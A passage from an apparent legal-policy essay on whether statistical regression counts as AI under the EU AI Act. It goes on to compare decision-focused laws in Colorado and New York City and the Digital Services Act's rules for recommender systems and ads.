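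Under the Act's wording, both the regression and the network infer. Recital 12 describes a capability to derive models from data, and the Commission ties the phrase "infers how" to the phase in which developers build the system. The regression derived three numbers from the log, and the network derived many more. Both also fit the Commission's description of supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples and then handles new cases.

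A regression's equation does fix in advance what it can learn, as the German actuaries would answer, but a network's layers also limit what it can learn, only much more loosely. The actuaries' points about autonomy and adaptiveness don't help their case much either, because the Act makes adaptiveness optional and the Commission counts a system as autonomous even if people type in its inputs.

The example also shows a limit on what paragraph 49 can exempt. Both models rank the posts in the same order, so they produce the same feed when ranking by clicks alone. If regression were a "basic statistical learning rule", the neural network would also fall outside the Act here, since a regression matches its performance. The Commission can't have meant that, because it describes neural networks as a kind of machine learning behind many recent breakthroughs. The phrase must refer to something as simple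 as an average, so paragraph 49 does not exempt regression.

### Two readings of paragraph 42

That leaves paragraph 42, in the group on mathematical optimisation. It excludes systems that improve such optimisation or that "accelerate and approximate traditional, well established optimisation methods", then adds "such as linear or logistic regression methods". Lawyers disagree about what the added words describe.

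The Commission's mention of regression may describe the excluded systems, so that regression itself is not AI. The next sentence supports this reading, because the Commission accepts there that "those models" can infer but denies that they go beyond basic data processing, and regression is a model. The Commission also mentions many years of established use as a sign that a system does not go beyond basic data processing, which suits regression much better than a new tool for speeding up simulations. Data Protection Report read the paragraph this way and expected it to be "hugely impactful" for lenders and insurers. The German Association of Actuaries also welcomed the mention of regression, and asked the Commission to extend it to all generalised linear models and generalised additive models.

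Alternatively, regression may be an example of the established methods that the excluded systems accelerate. A program that speeds up a regression would then be exempt, but the regression itself would not. Another law firm, Reed Smith, structures the sentence this way in its summary, *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system*. The group's heading fits this reading, as do its examples, which are all learned shortcuts inside a larger calculation.

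The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a rights group, argued for coverage the day after the Commission published its guidelines. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) relies on paragraph 45, which distinguishes adjustments that improve a system's computational performance from adjustments to its decision-making model. A regression that helps decide who receives public benefits is a decision-making model, so ICCL concludes that the Act covers it. This inference is open to question because a fitted regression makes no adjustments while in use, so ICCL has to count the fitting itself as an adjustment.

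ICCL has a stronger argument from the Act's preamble. Under recital 12, an AI system goes beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling", and any one of the three is enough. Fitting a regression is modelling in any ordinary sense of the word. The Commission's definition of basic data processing, four paragraphs after the disputed one, also requires that a system involve no learning at any stage of its life, and a regression cannot meet that condition. ICCL also called it "bizarre" to treat years of use as evidence. When the Commission adopted the guidelines in July, it kept all the passages that ICCL had criticised.

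The sentence about "those models" is therefore good evidence that the Commission meant to exempt regression, but the Act's text is stronger evidence that it had no power to do so. A court can depart from the guidelines and would probably find that the Act covers regression. Until a court rules that way, a national authority that prefers not to regulate regression can cite paragraph 42.

### Credit scoring

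The disagreement has its largest practical effect in lending, because Annex III lists AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, and banks often use logistic regression for this.

Suppose two lenders refuse anyone with more than a 10% chance of default. One uses a regression and the other a neural network, and both estimate the same applicant's chance at 12%. If paragraph 42 exempts regression itself, only the lender with the network has a high-risk AI system and the resulting duties of testing, documentation and human oversight. If paragraph 42 exempts only tools that speed up calculations, both lenders have those duties. Data-protection law would still cover the applicant refused by regression. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* describes the Court of Justice's 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which producing a score counted as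 an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. That test applies whatever statistical method produced the score.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, do not settle whether a bank's regression counts as an AI system. Their first example of a high-risk credit system produces a number from a person's payment behaviour and income to support a decision on a loan or mortgage, as a bank's regression does. But the example is already described as "an AI system", and none of the credit-scoring examples mentions regression. On what counts as an AI system, the draft refers readers back to the 2025 guidelines, and so to paragraph 42.

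Where the draft does take a position, it mostly rules out other ways for lenders to avoid the high-risk rules. Human involvement does not change a system's risk class, so a score remains high-risk even if a loan officer can overrule it. Providers of some listed systems can claim an exemption for minor or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people, and estimating one person's chance of default is profiling. The European Commission also proposes to judge linked components together, so a bank could not have a neural network condense an applicant's spending into a single number, feed it to a regression and then call the whole system a regression. The European Central Bank accepts this too, since it wants to exempt GLMs only where they stand alone.

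Some lending falls outside the listed use in any case. The draft treats ordinary loans, mortgages and bank accounts as essential services, but not travel loans or premium credit cards. Systems that detect financial fraud or assess only companies are exempt.

The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for listed uses to 2 December 2027. Systems already in service by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly. A bank with an old scorecard may therefore have no new duties for years, even if regression counts as AI. This depends heavily on whether routine refitting is a significant change. For credit models, the Commission intends to look to banking law's test of a material change.

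The European Central Bank has a legitimate complaint about overlapping supervision. Banking law requires the models that set a bank's capital to also play an essential role in approving credit. A banking supervisor and an AI Act authority could therefore review the same regression at different times and give conflicting advice. But the ECB also concedes that banking supervisors generally "will not or cannot" check compliance with the AI Act, because their task is to keep banks sound. A model that predicts defaults accurately can keep a bank sound and still treat one group of applicants unfairly. Existing supervision is therefore a stronger reason to coordinate the two authorities than to remove one of them.

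### Who asked for the exemption

ABBL, the Luxembourg bankers' association, wants the Act's definition of AI to exclude linear and logistic regression explicitly. Leaseurope's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a similar request for the leasing industry, and Insurance Europe, the insurers' federation, wants confirmation that generalized linear models are out of scope. In its July comments on the draft high-risk guidelines, the Actuarial Association of Europe (2026) asked for an exclusion that would also cover mortality tables and Cox models, which estimate the time until an event such as death. It had reason to worry, because the draft's examples of high-risk systems include a life insurer's tool that relies on mortality tables.

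Financial supervisors have mostly asked only that GLMs not count as high-risk, which is a narrower request. The European Central Bank limited its request to credit scoring. In April, the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, wrote to the EU institutions about insurers' models. It argued that GLMs have been in use since the 1980s and are not autonomous, according to MLex's *Insurers seek to exclude their risk-assessment models from EU's AI Act* (2026). According to the Actuarial Association of Europe (2026), EIOPA proposed two amendments to the Digital Omnibus. One would exempt GLMs and GAMs under human supervision, and the other would give the EU's financial supervisors a say in guidance on the Act. EIOPA was still pressing the Commission on 10 July, when it published its *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026).

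The supervisors' support gives the case more weight than industry lobbying alone could, because supervisors know these models and have nothing to sell. But their reasons apply to finance. No solvency regulator reviews a social media platform's feed or a welfare office's use of regression to sort benefit claims. Exempting GLMs only for credit scoring or insurance would not affect the platform's regression ranker, whereas excluding regression from the definition of AI would free that ranker from the Article 5 bans and the literacy duty. The arguments from banks and insurers therefore support the exemption limited to finance much better than the general one.

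### Two cases at the Court of Justice

Only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a binding answer. It has received two references (sets of questions from a national court) on the Act, both from the Sofia District Court in Bulgaria. The Court had not decided either by May, when Smith (2026) described them in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts*.

Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025) explains that Case C-806/24 arose when the telecoms company Yettel sued a customer for unpaid charges and the customer objected to its automated fee calculation. The national court sent the CJEU 17 questions in November 2024. The questions, listed in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), mostly concern consumer law and Article 86 of the AI Act, which entitles people to an explanation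 of certain decisions made with high-risk AI systems. None concerns the definition of an AI system, though the CJEU might still have to address it, because Article 86 does not apply if the billing software is not AI. But a bill that multiplies usage by a tariff follows rules written by people, so a ruling on it would give little guidance on systems whose weights come from data.

Case C-245/25 began as a dispute between two insurers. An expert witness used software that simulates a road accident from data the expert enters, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on 'high-risk AI' reach top EU court* (2026). The Bulgarian court asks whether such software is high-risk under the part of Annex III that deals with the justice system. In its question, the court describes a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence", and the EU Court of Justice could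 reply that automated outcomes alone do not make a program AI. That would help clarify the definition, but it would not decide whether regression counts as AI unless the simulator used it.

The Court may not even get that far. Smith thinks neither reference can succeed on Article 86 yet, and in the accident case the Bulgarian court has asked whether it may refer questions about provisions that do not yet apply. A dispute over a refused loan would raise the regression question directly, but the duties on credit scoring do not start until December 2027. A case about an Article 5 ban could come sooner, because the bans and the definition have applied since February 2025.

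## The case for defining the decision instead of the technology

Whether regression counts as AI would matter much less if the law applied regardless of the method a tool uses. A family rejected by a landlord loses the flat whether its score came from a neural network, a regression or a simple points table. On this view, legislators should list the decisions that can seriously damage a person's life, such as those about jobs, homes and credit, and attach duties to any tool that influences one of them.

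American credit law has regulated the decision instead of the technology since the 1970s. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to the lender's reasons, however the lender reached its decision. Lenders have since changed their scoring methods, but this duty has never depended on whether a method counts as AI. The approach is also easier on businesses in one respect, because an employer knows without technical advice when it is rejecting an applicant. A shopkeeper's sales forecast needs no exemption, because it isn't a decision about a person.

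Colorado has tried this approach in two rather different statutes. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the second as shifting attention from the technology to its real-world outcomes.

### Colorado's 2024 act

The first statute, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), still depended partly on technology. A system first had to be AI under a definition close to the OECD's. The landlord's regression would have met that definition, but the 1995 points table would not have.

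Most of the duties applied only to "high-risk" systems, those that, when deployed, make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in making one. A decision was consequential if it had a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether a Colorado resident gets any of the following, or on the cost or terms: education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

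In the EU, the provider's intended purpose mostly settles the risk class, while in Colorado the class depended on what the tool did in use. If a landlord asked a general chatbot to rank prospective tenants and relied on the answer, the chatbot became high-risk for that use, whatever its maker had intended.

The Colorado General Assembly defined a substantial factor as one that assisted in making the decision, could alter the outcome, and came from an AI system. The definition included any prediction or recommendation about a consumer that someone used as a basis for the decision. This threshold is low, because a system could meet it without changing anyone's result.

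The act also listed eighteen technologies that were not high-risk, including calculators, databases, spreadsheets, spell-checkers and chatbots whose terms of use prohibit harmful content. The list didn't change which systems were high-risk, because each item lost its exclusion if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one, the same condition that made any system high-risk. A spreadsheet that was a substantial factor in a loan decision, for example, was high-risk despite being on the list. The legislators may only have wanted to reassure people. A separate exclusion, for systems intended to perform a "narrow procedural task", had no such condition, so it did exempt some systems that would otherwise have been high-risk.

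Developers of high-risk systems and deployers, the businesses that used them, had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which the act defined to include unlawful differences in impact as well as treatment. Deployers also needed a risk management programme, and had to complete an impact assessment every year and another within ninety days of any substantial modification. They had to warn people before the decision. If the decision went against someone, the deployer had to give the main reasons, let the person correct wrong data and offer an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. Deployers with fewer than fifty staff could skip the programme and the assessments if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data.

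Older statistical scoring would in principle have come under these duties, but many of the firms that rely on it could avoid them. An insurer was in full compliance if it was subject to a separate Colorado statute on insurers' use of consumer data and predictive models. Hall & Evans, a law firm that lobbies for insurers, wrote in its *2024 End of Session Report* that the bill as introduced would have put insurers under two regulators, and that the industry's lobbyists "succeeded in exempting most of the insurance industry". A bank was in full compliance if its supervisors already applied equivalent guidance on high-risk AI that required regular audits for discrimination. The banks' exemption is easier to defend than the insurers' because it depended on what the supervisors checked.

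### Delay, lawsuit and replacement

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 act "with reservations". Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) reports that he warned of a complex compliance regime and a patchwork of state laws, and later convened a working group to revise the policy. Industry groups sent in their own versions. In a marked-up copy of the act, the software industry group BSA (2024) tied the high-risk label to whether a system's purpose was to make a consequential decision, which would have excluded the landlord's chatbot.

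The duties were due to start in February 2026. In a special session in August 2025, legislators postponed them to 30 June 2026 without settling what should change. In December 2025, an executive order by President Trump singled out the Colorado act as "excessive State regulation", according to Holland & Knight (2026). In April, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the act on constitutional grounds, and the US Justice Department joined its side. On 27 April, a federal magistrate judge barred the state from enforcing the act, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*. Attorney General Phil Weiser had confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler.

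In May Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaced the 2024 act before it took effect, so nobody knows how courts would have read the 2024 definitions.

| | 2024 act (never in effect) | 2026 act (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | A machine-based system that "infers" how to generate outputs | Technology that computes an output from personal data to make, guide or assist a decision about someone |
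| Link to the decision | Can alter the outcome | Is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome |
| Subjects | Eight | Seven, without legal services |
| Advertising | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Main duties | Reasonable care, risk programme, impact assessments, notices, appeal | Notices, explanation, correction of data, human review |

The new definition of automated decision-making technology is closer to the pure form of the argument because it does not require inference. A points table written by staff counts if a computer applies it to an applicant's personal data, and so does a regression. The two lenders in the credit example, one using a regression and the other a neural network, would be in the same position.

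Coverage can still depend on the technology, however, because the 2026 act excludes spreadsheets that "require human analysis" and use no machine learning. Suppose the landlord's staff type each applicant's details into a spreadsheet that holds the weights of a fitted regression, then look at the result and decide. A lawyer would have to say whether that spreadsheet uses machine learning. The same regression inside a web application is clearly covered, so the landlord might avoid regulation by keeping it in the spreadsheet.

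Other changes to the list of subjects are small but practical. Work is covered only if it may create an employer-employee relationship, so a platform that scores self-employed drivers can argue that it is not covered. Housing now means the lease or purchase of a home in Colorado. Insurers subject to the separate insurance statute still count as compliant, but only for the business of insurance. An insurer that uses a scoring tool to screen its own job applicants has the same duties as any other employer, which suits a decision-based approach better than a blanket exemption would. Banks have lost their exemption, but a lender can still use the notice it sends under federal credit law if the notice also contains what Colorado requires.

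The duties shrank a good deal. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules* lists mandatory risk programmes, impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care among those removed. The remaining duties mostly help people after a decision has been made. If a tool materially influenced a decision that went against someone, the business has thirty days to explain the tool's role. The person can then ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision, look at the primary evidence and not default to the system's output.

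The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), filed in August, show what such an explanation might contain. In one example, a landlord charges a tenant a deposit of two months' rent instead of one because software scored the tenant's likelihood of property damage at 82 out of 100. The landlord would have to disclose the score and say that it was based on the tenant's rental history and credit score. The explanation would be much the same whether the software used a regression or a neural network.

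### Why a feed drops out

Ordering posts is not one of the listed kinds of decision, so under the 2024 act the neural and regression feed rankers were both AI but not high-risk. Under the 2026 act, it hardly matters whether either ranker or the newest-first feed counts as automated decision-making technology, because the duties apply only to technology that materially influences a consequential decision.

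One duty in the 2024 act did not depend on a consequential decision. Anyone offering an AI system "intended to interact with consumers" had to tell them that it was AI, unless that would be obvious. A platform could have argued that people scrolling through a feed do not interact with its ranker. The 2026 act has no such duty. The companion Chatbot Safety Act requires disclosure, but only for conversational services.

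The 2026 act also excludes "advertising, marketing, differentiated product recommendations, search, or content moderation" from consequential decisions. Ordering posts by predicted likes does not clearly fit any of these categories, and content moderation usually means something closer to removing a post. But a social media platform does not need the exclusion, because its feed is already outside the listed subjects.

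The act can cover the same kind of software when it ranks people instead of posts. On a recruitment site, one ranker might order vacancies for a jobseeker and another might order candidates for an employer. The vacancy ranker looks like search or recommendation, which the act excludes. The candidate ranker affects who gets selected for a job, so the act covers it if the employer relies on it.

Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X is evidence that harm doesn't come only from single decisions, which weakens the case for leaving feeds out. The ranked feed shifted users' political views through a great many small choices about which post to show next. None of those choices had a significant effect on anyone, so no list of significant decisions, however long, could have covered them. Supporters can reasonably reply that a media or platform law should deal with this, but they would then be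 conceding that their approach covers only part of what people fear from automated systems.

### When a job, home or loan ad may stay in

The hard case is Ben, to whom the ad delivery system showed shoes instead of a vacancy. The 2024 act had no exclusion for advertising, and its list included an "employment opportunity" as well as employment. Its definition of algorithmic discrimination also made an exception for using a high-risk system solely to expand a pool of applicants in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. That exception would serve little purpose unless some systems for reaching applicants could be high-risk.

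A platform would have replied that Ben could still have found the vacancy elsewhere and applied, so one missing ad had no effect comparable to a legal one. For a single ad, the platform probably had the better argument. Ben's argument would be much stronger if the employer advertised nowhere else, or if the system kept job ads from him for months.

The 2026 act defines a consequential decision as any decision about a person that "relates to" access to a listed subject. The decision no longer needs to have a legal or similarly significant effect, so choosing who hears about a vacancy fits this definition fairly well. But the act excludes advertising, with no exception for jobs, homes or loans, so it doesn't cover Ben's case.

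An ad can still announce a decision that the law covers. Suppose a lender's model picks the people who qualify for a credit card at 12% interest, and the lender sends only them a "pre-approved" offer. The offer is marketing, but the model is deciding who is eligible for credit, and the lender could hardly avoid the law by announcing the result in an ad. It would have a better chance if the model only predicted who was likely to respond, because it could then say that everyone else remained free to apply. The two models might well pick many of the same people.

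General discrimination law still applies. The Colorado General Assembly preserved existing rights under the state's anti-discrimination statute and provided that using automated technology in a consequential decision does not excuse breaking other laws. If the delivery system unlawfully favoured one sex, Ben might have a claim. But he would not get a notice under the 2026 act, and without one he is unlikely ever to learn that he missed an ad.

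### Virginia, Connecticut and Texas

In early 2025, Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094, a bill modeled on Colorado's law, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it in March, saying it would harm jobs and investment. The bill covered AI systems "specifically intended" to make a consequential decision autonomously or to be a substantial factor in one, so a general chatbot would not have been covered just because the landlord used it. A content feed would have been outside the bill for the same reason as in Colorado. A job ad would have raised the same argument about opportunities, but the platform could also have said that it built its delivery system to sell advertising, not to decide who gets work.

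Connecticut's Senate passed similar bills, both numbered SB 2, in 2024 and 2025, but Governor Ned Lamont opposed them and neither became law. The state has since regulated some uses more narrowly. According to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, a new law, the CART Act, has applied since October. Among other things, employers giving federally required advance notice of mass layoffs must now disclose whether the layoffs involved AI. That duty does not cover feeds or ads, and mass layoffs are hard for an employer to hide.

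Texas moved furthest from the model. Its first draft, HB 1709, included duties for high-risk systems like Colorado's, but HB 149, which passed in 2025, replaced them for private companies with intent-based bans. Because those bans do not depend on a list of decisions, they can cover a feed or an ad system, but only where somebody can prove intent.

### How much the tool must sway the decision

Software plays some part in nearly every decision about a job or a loan, even if it only stores the application. A law that defines the decision instead of the technology therefore needs a test of how much a tool must influence the decision before duties apply, and a small change to that test changes whether the law covers a great many tools.

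Suppose an employer scores each applicant's interview out of 100 and also runs a learned tool that scores CVs out of 100. Applicants need a combined 65 to go through. Noor gets 68 for her interview, but the tool gives her CV only 30. (These numbers are invented.)

- If the tool counts for half: 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 68 = 49, and she is out.
- If the tool counts for a tenth: 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 68 = 64.2, and she is still out.

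She would have passed on her interview alone. A tool with a small weight changes few results, mostly those near the pass mark, but the affected applicants have as much reason to complain as anyone else.

Under the rule its enforcement agency wrote, New York City's hiring law covers a score that counts for more than any other single criterion. The two Colorado tests are easier to meet.

| How the employer weights the scores | Colorado 2024 | Colorado 2026 | New York City |
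|---|---|---|---|
| Tool 10%, interview 90% | Covered | Arguable | Not covered |
| Tool 50%, interview 50% | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Tool 40%, two interviewers 30% each | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Under the 2024 act, the tool was a substantial factor in all three cases because it could alter the outcome. Under the 2026 act, the output must be a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one, and must also affect the outcome. The 10% tool affected Noor's outcome, but an employer could argue that a tenth is trivial. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft implies that the middle case is covered, because one of its sample explanations is addressed to a rejected candidate whose automated score counted equally with the interviewers' scores.

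California's test, whether a system replaces or substantially replaces a human, is narrower than Colorado's. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect a system's risk class.

Because the act's scope depends so much on the phrase "materially influence", the legislature let the attorney general clarify it with presumptions and examples. This clarification has become the most contested part of the new act. The August draft rules proposed two tests and asked the public to choose between them. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* says the choice will decide whether some of the most common recruiting tools are covered. An interim draft followed on 6 October. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw,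 2026) asked the department to narrow its presumption of material influence to the statutory standard and to leave at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. At the hearing on 26 October, the privacy group EPIC asked for stronger rules, as it had in written comments with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay.

A presumption matters here because Noor knows that she was rejected, but only the employer knows the weights. If the law presumes that a score influenced the decision, the employer has to open its records to show otherwise. Without that presumption, the attorney general first has to find out whether the score influenced the decision.

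Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the start date in *A view from DC*, written weeks before that date. Davis Wright Tremaine had warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's lawsuit could delay the start.

### New York City's rule for hiring tools

New York City has the longest experience with such a test. Its Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, covers automated employment decision tools. The definition, as quoted in RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), includes "any computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics", or artificial intelligence. Logistic regression is statistical modelling, so the law can cover it whether or not it counts as AI. The process must issue a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, that an employer uses to "substantially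 assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, then wrote a rule that says what those words mean. A tool qualifies in one of these ways:

- The employer relies on the output alone.
- The employer weighs the output more heavily than any other criterion.
- The employer uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

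Under the rule, a score that counts for half does not "substantially assist" a decision unless the employer also uses the score to overrule someone, though the phrase could easily have covered such a score. The department also required that a computer at least partly choose the inputs or their importance, which excludes points tables that staff wrote themselves.

Under the weighting test, an employer can avoid the law by combining criteria, without changing any candidate's total. In the last row of the table above, the tool counts for 40% and each of the two interviewers for 30%, so the tool weighs more than any other criterion and the law applies. If the employer averages the two interviewers into one "interview score" worth 60%, Noor and every other candidate keep the same total, but the tool is no longer the heaviest criterion and the law no longer applies.

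The law does not cover people who never applied, because the city's rule defines a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific position. This excludes ad delivery systems that decide who sees a job ad and tools that search for people to invite to apply.

A covered employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias each year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, the selection rate of one group divided by that of the most-selected group. If the tool passes 60 of 200 men (30%) and 21 of 100 women (21%), the ratio for women is 0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70. As a rule of thumb, US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 does not require the employer to do anything about a low ratio except publish it, but an employer with a ratio of 0.70 still has reason to hope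 that its tool is not covered.

The audits also leave plenty to judgement. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules let auditors decide how to access the algorithm and what evidence to collect. An employer may leave out some historical data, as long as it says so. According to *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino of the auditing firm Eticas ran into problems with data reliability and demographic coverage when they built software to automate these audits.

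### What low disclosure shows

*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) was the first large check on employers. Acting as job applicants would, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

The law leaves each employer to judge whether its tool is covered, and an employer that judges it is not does not have to post an audit. For this reason, Wright and colleagues explicitly decline to conclude that 95% of employers are breaking the law, and call the situation "null compliance". An employer with no audit on its website may have no scoring tool, may have one that counts for less than the interview, or may have a covered tool and be ignoring the law. Outsiders cannot tell which.

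The students had no way to find out how many of the 391 used a covered tool, and applicants can't find out either. If 20 did, the 18 posted audits would mean 90% compliance. If half did, compliance would be about 9%.

Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. Hiring tools may be mostly fair by this measure, or employers with worse results may have dropped the tool or decided that it was not covered after all. Because publishing is in effect partly voluntary, the published audits are a poor sample of the tools in use.

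A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city's department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies. RiskTemplate reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among the same 32. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), they called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints.

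This is better evidence of actual violations than the student study, because two sets of officials looked at the same companies and one found far more. But the 17 are potential violations, so they don't show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The rate also can't be applied to the rest of the city without knowing how the 32 were chosen.

The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), adds that the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose AI use or post audits. A complaint system cannot make up for that, because applicants who are not told about a tool do not know they have anything to complain about.

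Neither study shows that employers changed their weights or merged their criteria to escape the law. Showing that would require the scoring formulas from before and after July 2023, but Wright's students saw only what applicants see, and the Comptroller was auditing the city's department. The two studies do establish that an employer could escape this way without anyone outside the company noticing. I expect some have done so, given how little effort it takes, but simple neglect would also explain the missing disclosures.

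The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees.

Colorado's 2026 act partly addresses the problem by requiring businesses that use covered tools to keep records for three years, which would let the attorney general reconstruct how much a score counted. But the requirement applies only if the tool materially influences a decision. If an employer concludes that its tool doesn't, it will keep no such records, and its conclusion will be hard to check.

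## The case for laws written for ranking systems themselves

Laws about important decisions don't cover feeds, so some legislators have written laws about ranking itself. Such a law applies whether or not the software is AI, so the same duties apply to the neural feed ranker and the regression feed ranker. It also covers handwritten ranking rules, which fall outside the EU AI Act's bans.

A law written for ranking systems can also impose duties that suit them. For feeds, it can require a version that ignores the user's history, and it can address harm that builds up over thousands of posts. The EU, China, California and New York all have such rules, with quite different definitions.

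### The EU's definition of a recommender system

The *Digital Services Act* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2022), or DSA, regulates online services that carry other people's content. When the DSA and the AI Act were both proposals, Schwemer compared them and argued that each might regulate recommender systems directly or indirectly. Only the DSA ended up with duties written for recommender systems, and opponents of adding feeds to the AI Act's high-risk list have argued that the DSA made this addition unnecessary.

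Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions* reproduces the definition. A recommender system is a "fully or partially automated system" that an online platform uses for suggesting or prioritising information, including search results, or for "otherwise determining the relative order or prominence of information displayed". The definition does not mention inference, models, learning or autonomy.

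The newest-first feed therefore qualifies as a recommender system under the DSA, because it is automated, a platform uses it, and sorting by time determines the relative order of the posts. AI definitions that depend on inference don't cover this feed, while the DSA does so regardless of how the feed works.

The definition is also narrow because it covers only systems used by online platforms, which store information that their users provide and spread it to the public. A film service that streams only titles it has licensed is not an online platform, even if it arranges its home page with the same kind of neural network that a social feed uses.

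### Explaining the ranking and offering another

Article 27 requires platforms to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. They must include at least the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. Platforms that offer several ways of ordering content must let users switch between them directly from the feed.

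Posts A and B show how little this can reveal. Their platform gave a like a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 15, which put post A first. The platform could write that it ranks posts by how likely the user is to like or comment on them, and that comments count for more because they take more effort. That would probably satisfy Article 27, but users would not learn that comments had a weight of 15, or that post B would have come first with any comment weight below 10. X went well beyond this duty when it published its production weights.

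Article 38 also requires very large online platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one option without profiling for each of their recommender systems. Both learned rankers profile people, since they predict what each user will do. The newest-first feed is a recommender system under Article 3 too. It uses a list of followed accounts but evaluates nothing about the user, so a platform can offer it to comply with Article 38.

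But platforms don't have to choose that alternative. They can rank a feed with a neural network that predicts which videos the general public will watch to the end, still maximising engagement without profiling anyone. TikTok's non-personalised option, for example, shows popular videos from the user's area and around the world.

Platforms can also make it hard for users to keep a non-profiled feed. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to give Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram a non-profiled feed that the apps would not automatically switch off. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, brought the case, and Meta said it would appeal.

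### Risk assessments for the largest platforms

Articles 34 and 35 put the heaviest duties on very large platforms and search engines. At least once a year, these companies must assess the systemic risks of their services, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, civic discourse, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental wellbeing. They must consider how the design of their recommender systems and their ad selection systems affect each risk.

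If a feed shifts its users' political views, as X's did in Gauthier and colleagues' experiment, the platform has to examine that effect as a possible risk to civic discourse, whatever method the ranker uses.

The companies must also carry out an assessment before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. X's frequent changes to the weights on likes and "not interested" would probably not reach that threshold individually, but replacing the whole model could. In January 2026 the European Commission extended its investigation of X to cover the risks of moving to a recommender built on Grok, xAI's chatbot.

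After assessing the risks, a platform must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" steps to reduce them. Article 35 gives examples, such as testing and adapting the recommender system. A platform worried about polarisation could rank posts that bridge political divides higher, as Stray and colleagues did with their browser extension. But the DSA sets no ranking formula, so the Commission and the platform have to argue over whether the steps are enough. Independent auditors check compliance each year, and the Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

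### Advertisements under the DSA

The ad delivery system probably does not count as a recommender system under the DSA, which regulates ads in separate articles and, in Article 34, lists systems for selecting ads separately from recommender systems. It might count as one because an ad is information and the auction determines which ad a user sees, but the platform has duties under either reading.

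Under Article 26, a platform must label each ad, name the advertiser and whoever paid, and give the user meaningful information about the main parameters used to select that user. When the auction showed a job ad to Ana and a shoe ad to Ben, each could have found out why they saw their own ad, but Ben would have learned nothing about the job.

Article 26 also bans ads that rely on profiling with sensitive data, such as health, religion, ethnic origin or sexual orientation. Sex and age are not on that list, so the ban would not stop a delivery system that had learned to show a job ad mostly to men. Article 28 bans profiled ads when the platform is reasonably certain that the user is a minor.

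Article 39 also requires very large platforms to keep a public, searchable repository of ads. Each entry stays up for a year after the ad last ran and must include the ad itself, the dates, the number of people reached and the main parameters the advertiser used to include or exclude groups. Suppose the recruitment agency had targeted all adults in Lyon and its ad had reached 7,000 men and 3,000 women. The repository would have to show the target and the total of 10,000, but not the split. An outsider could confirm that the agency excluded nobody, but not that the auction had delivered the ad mostly to men.

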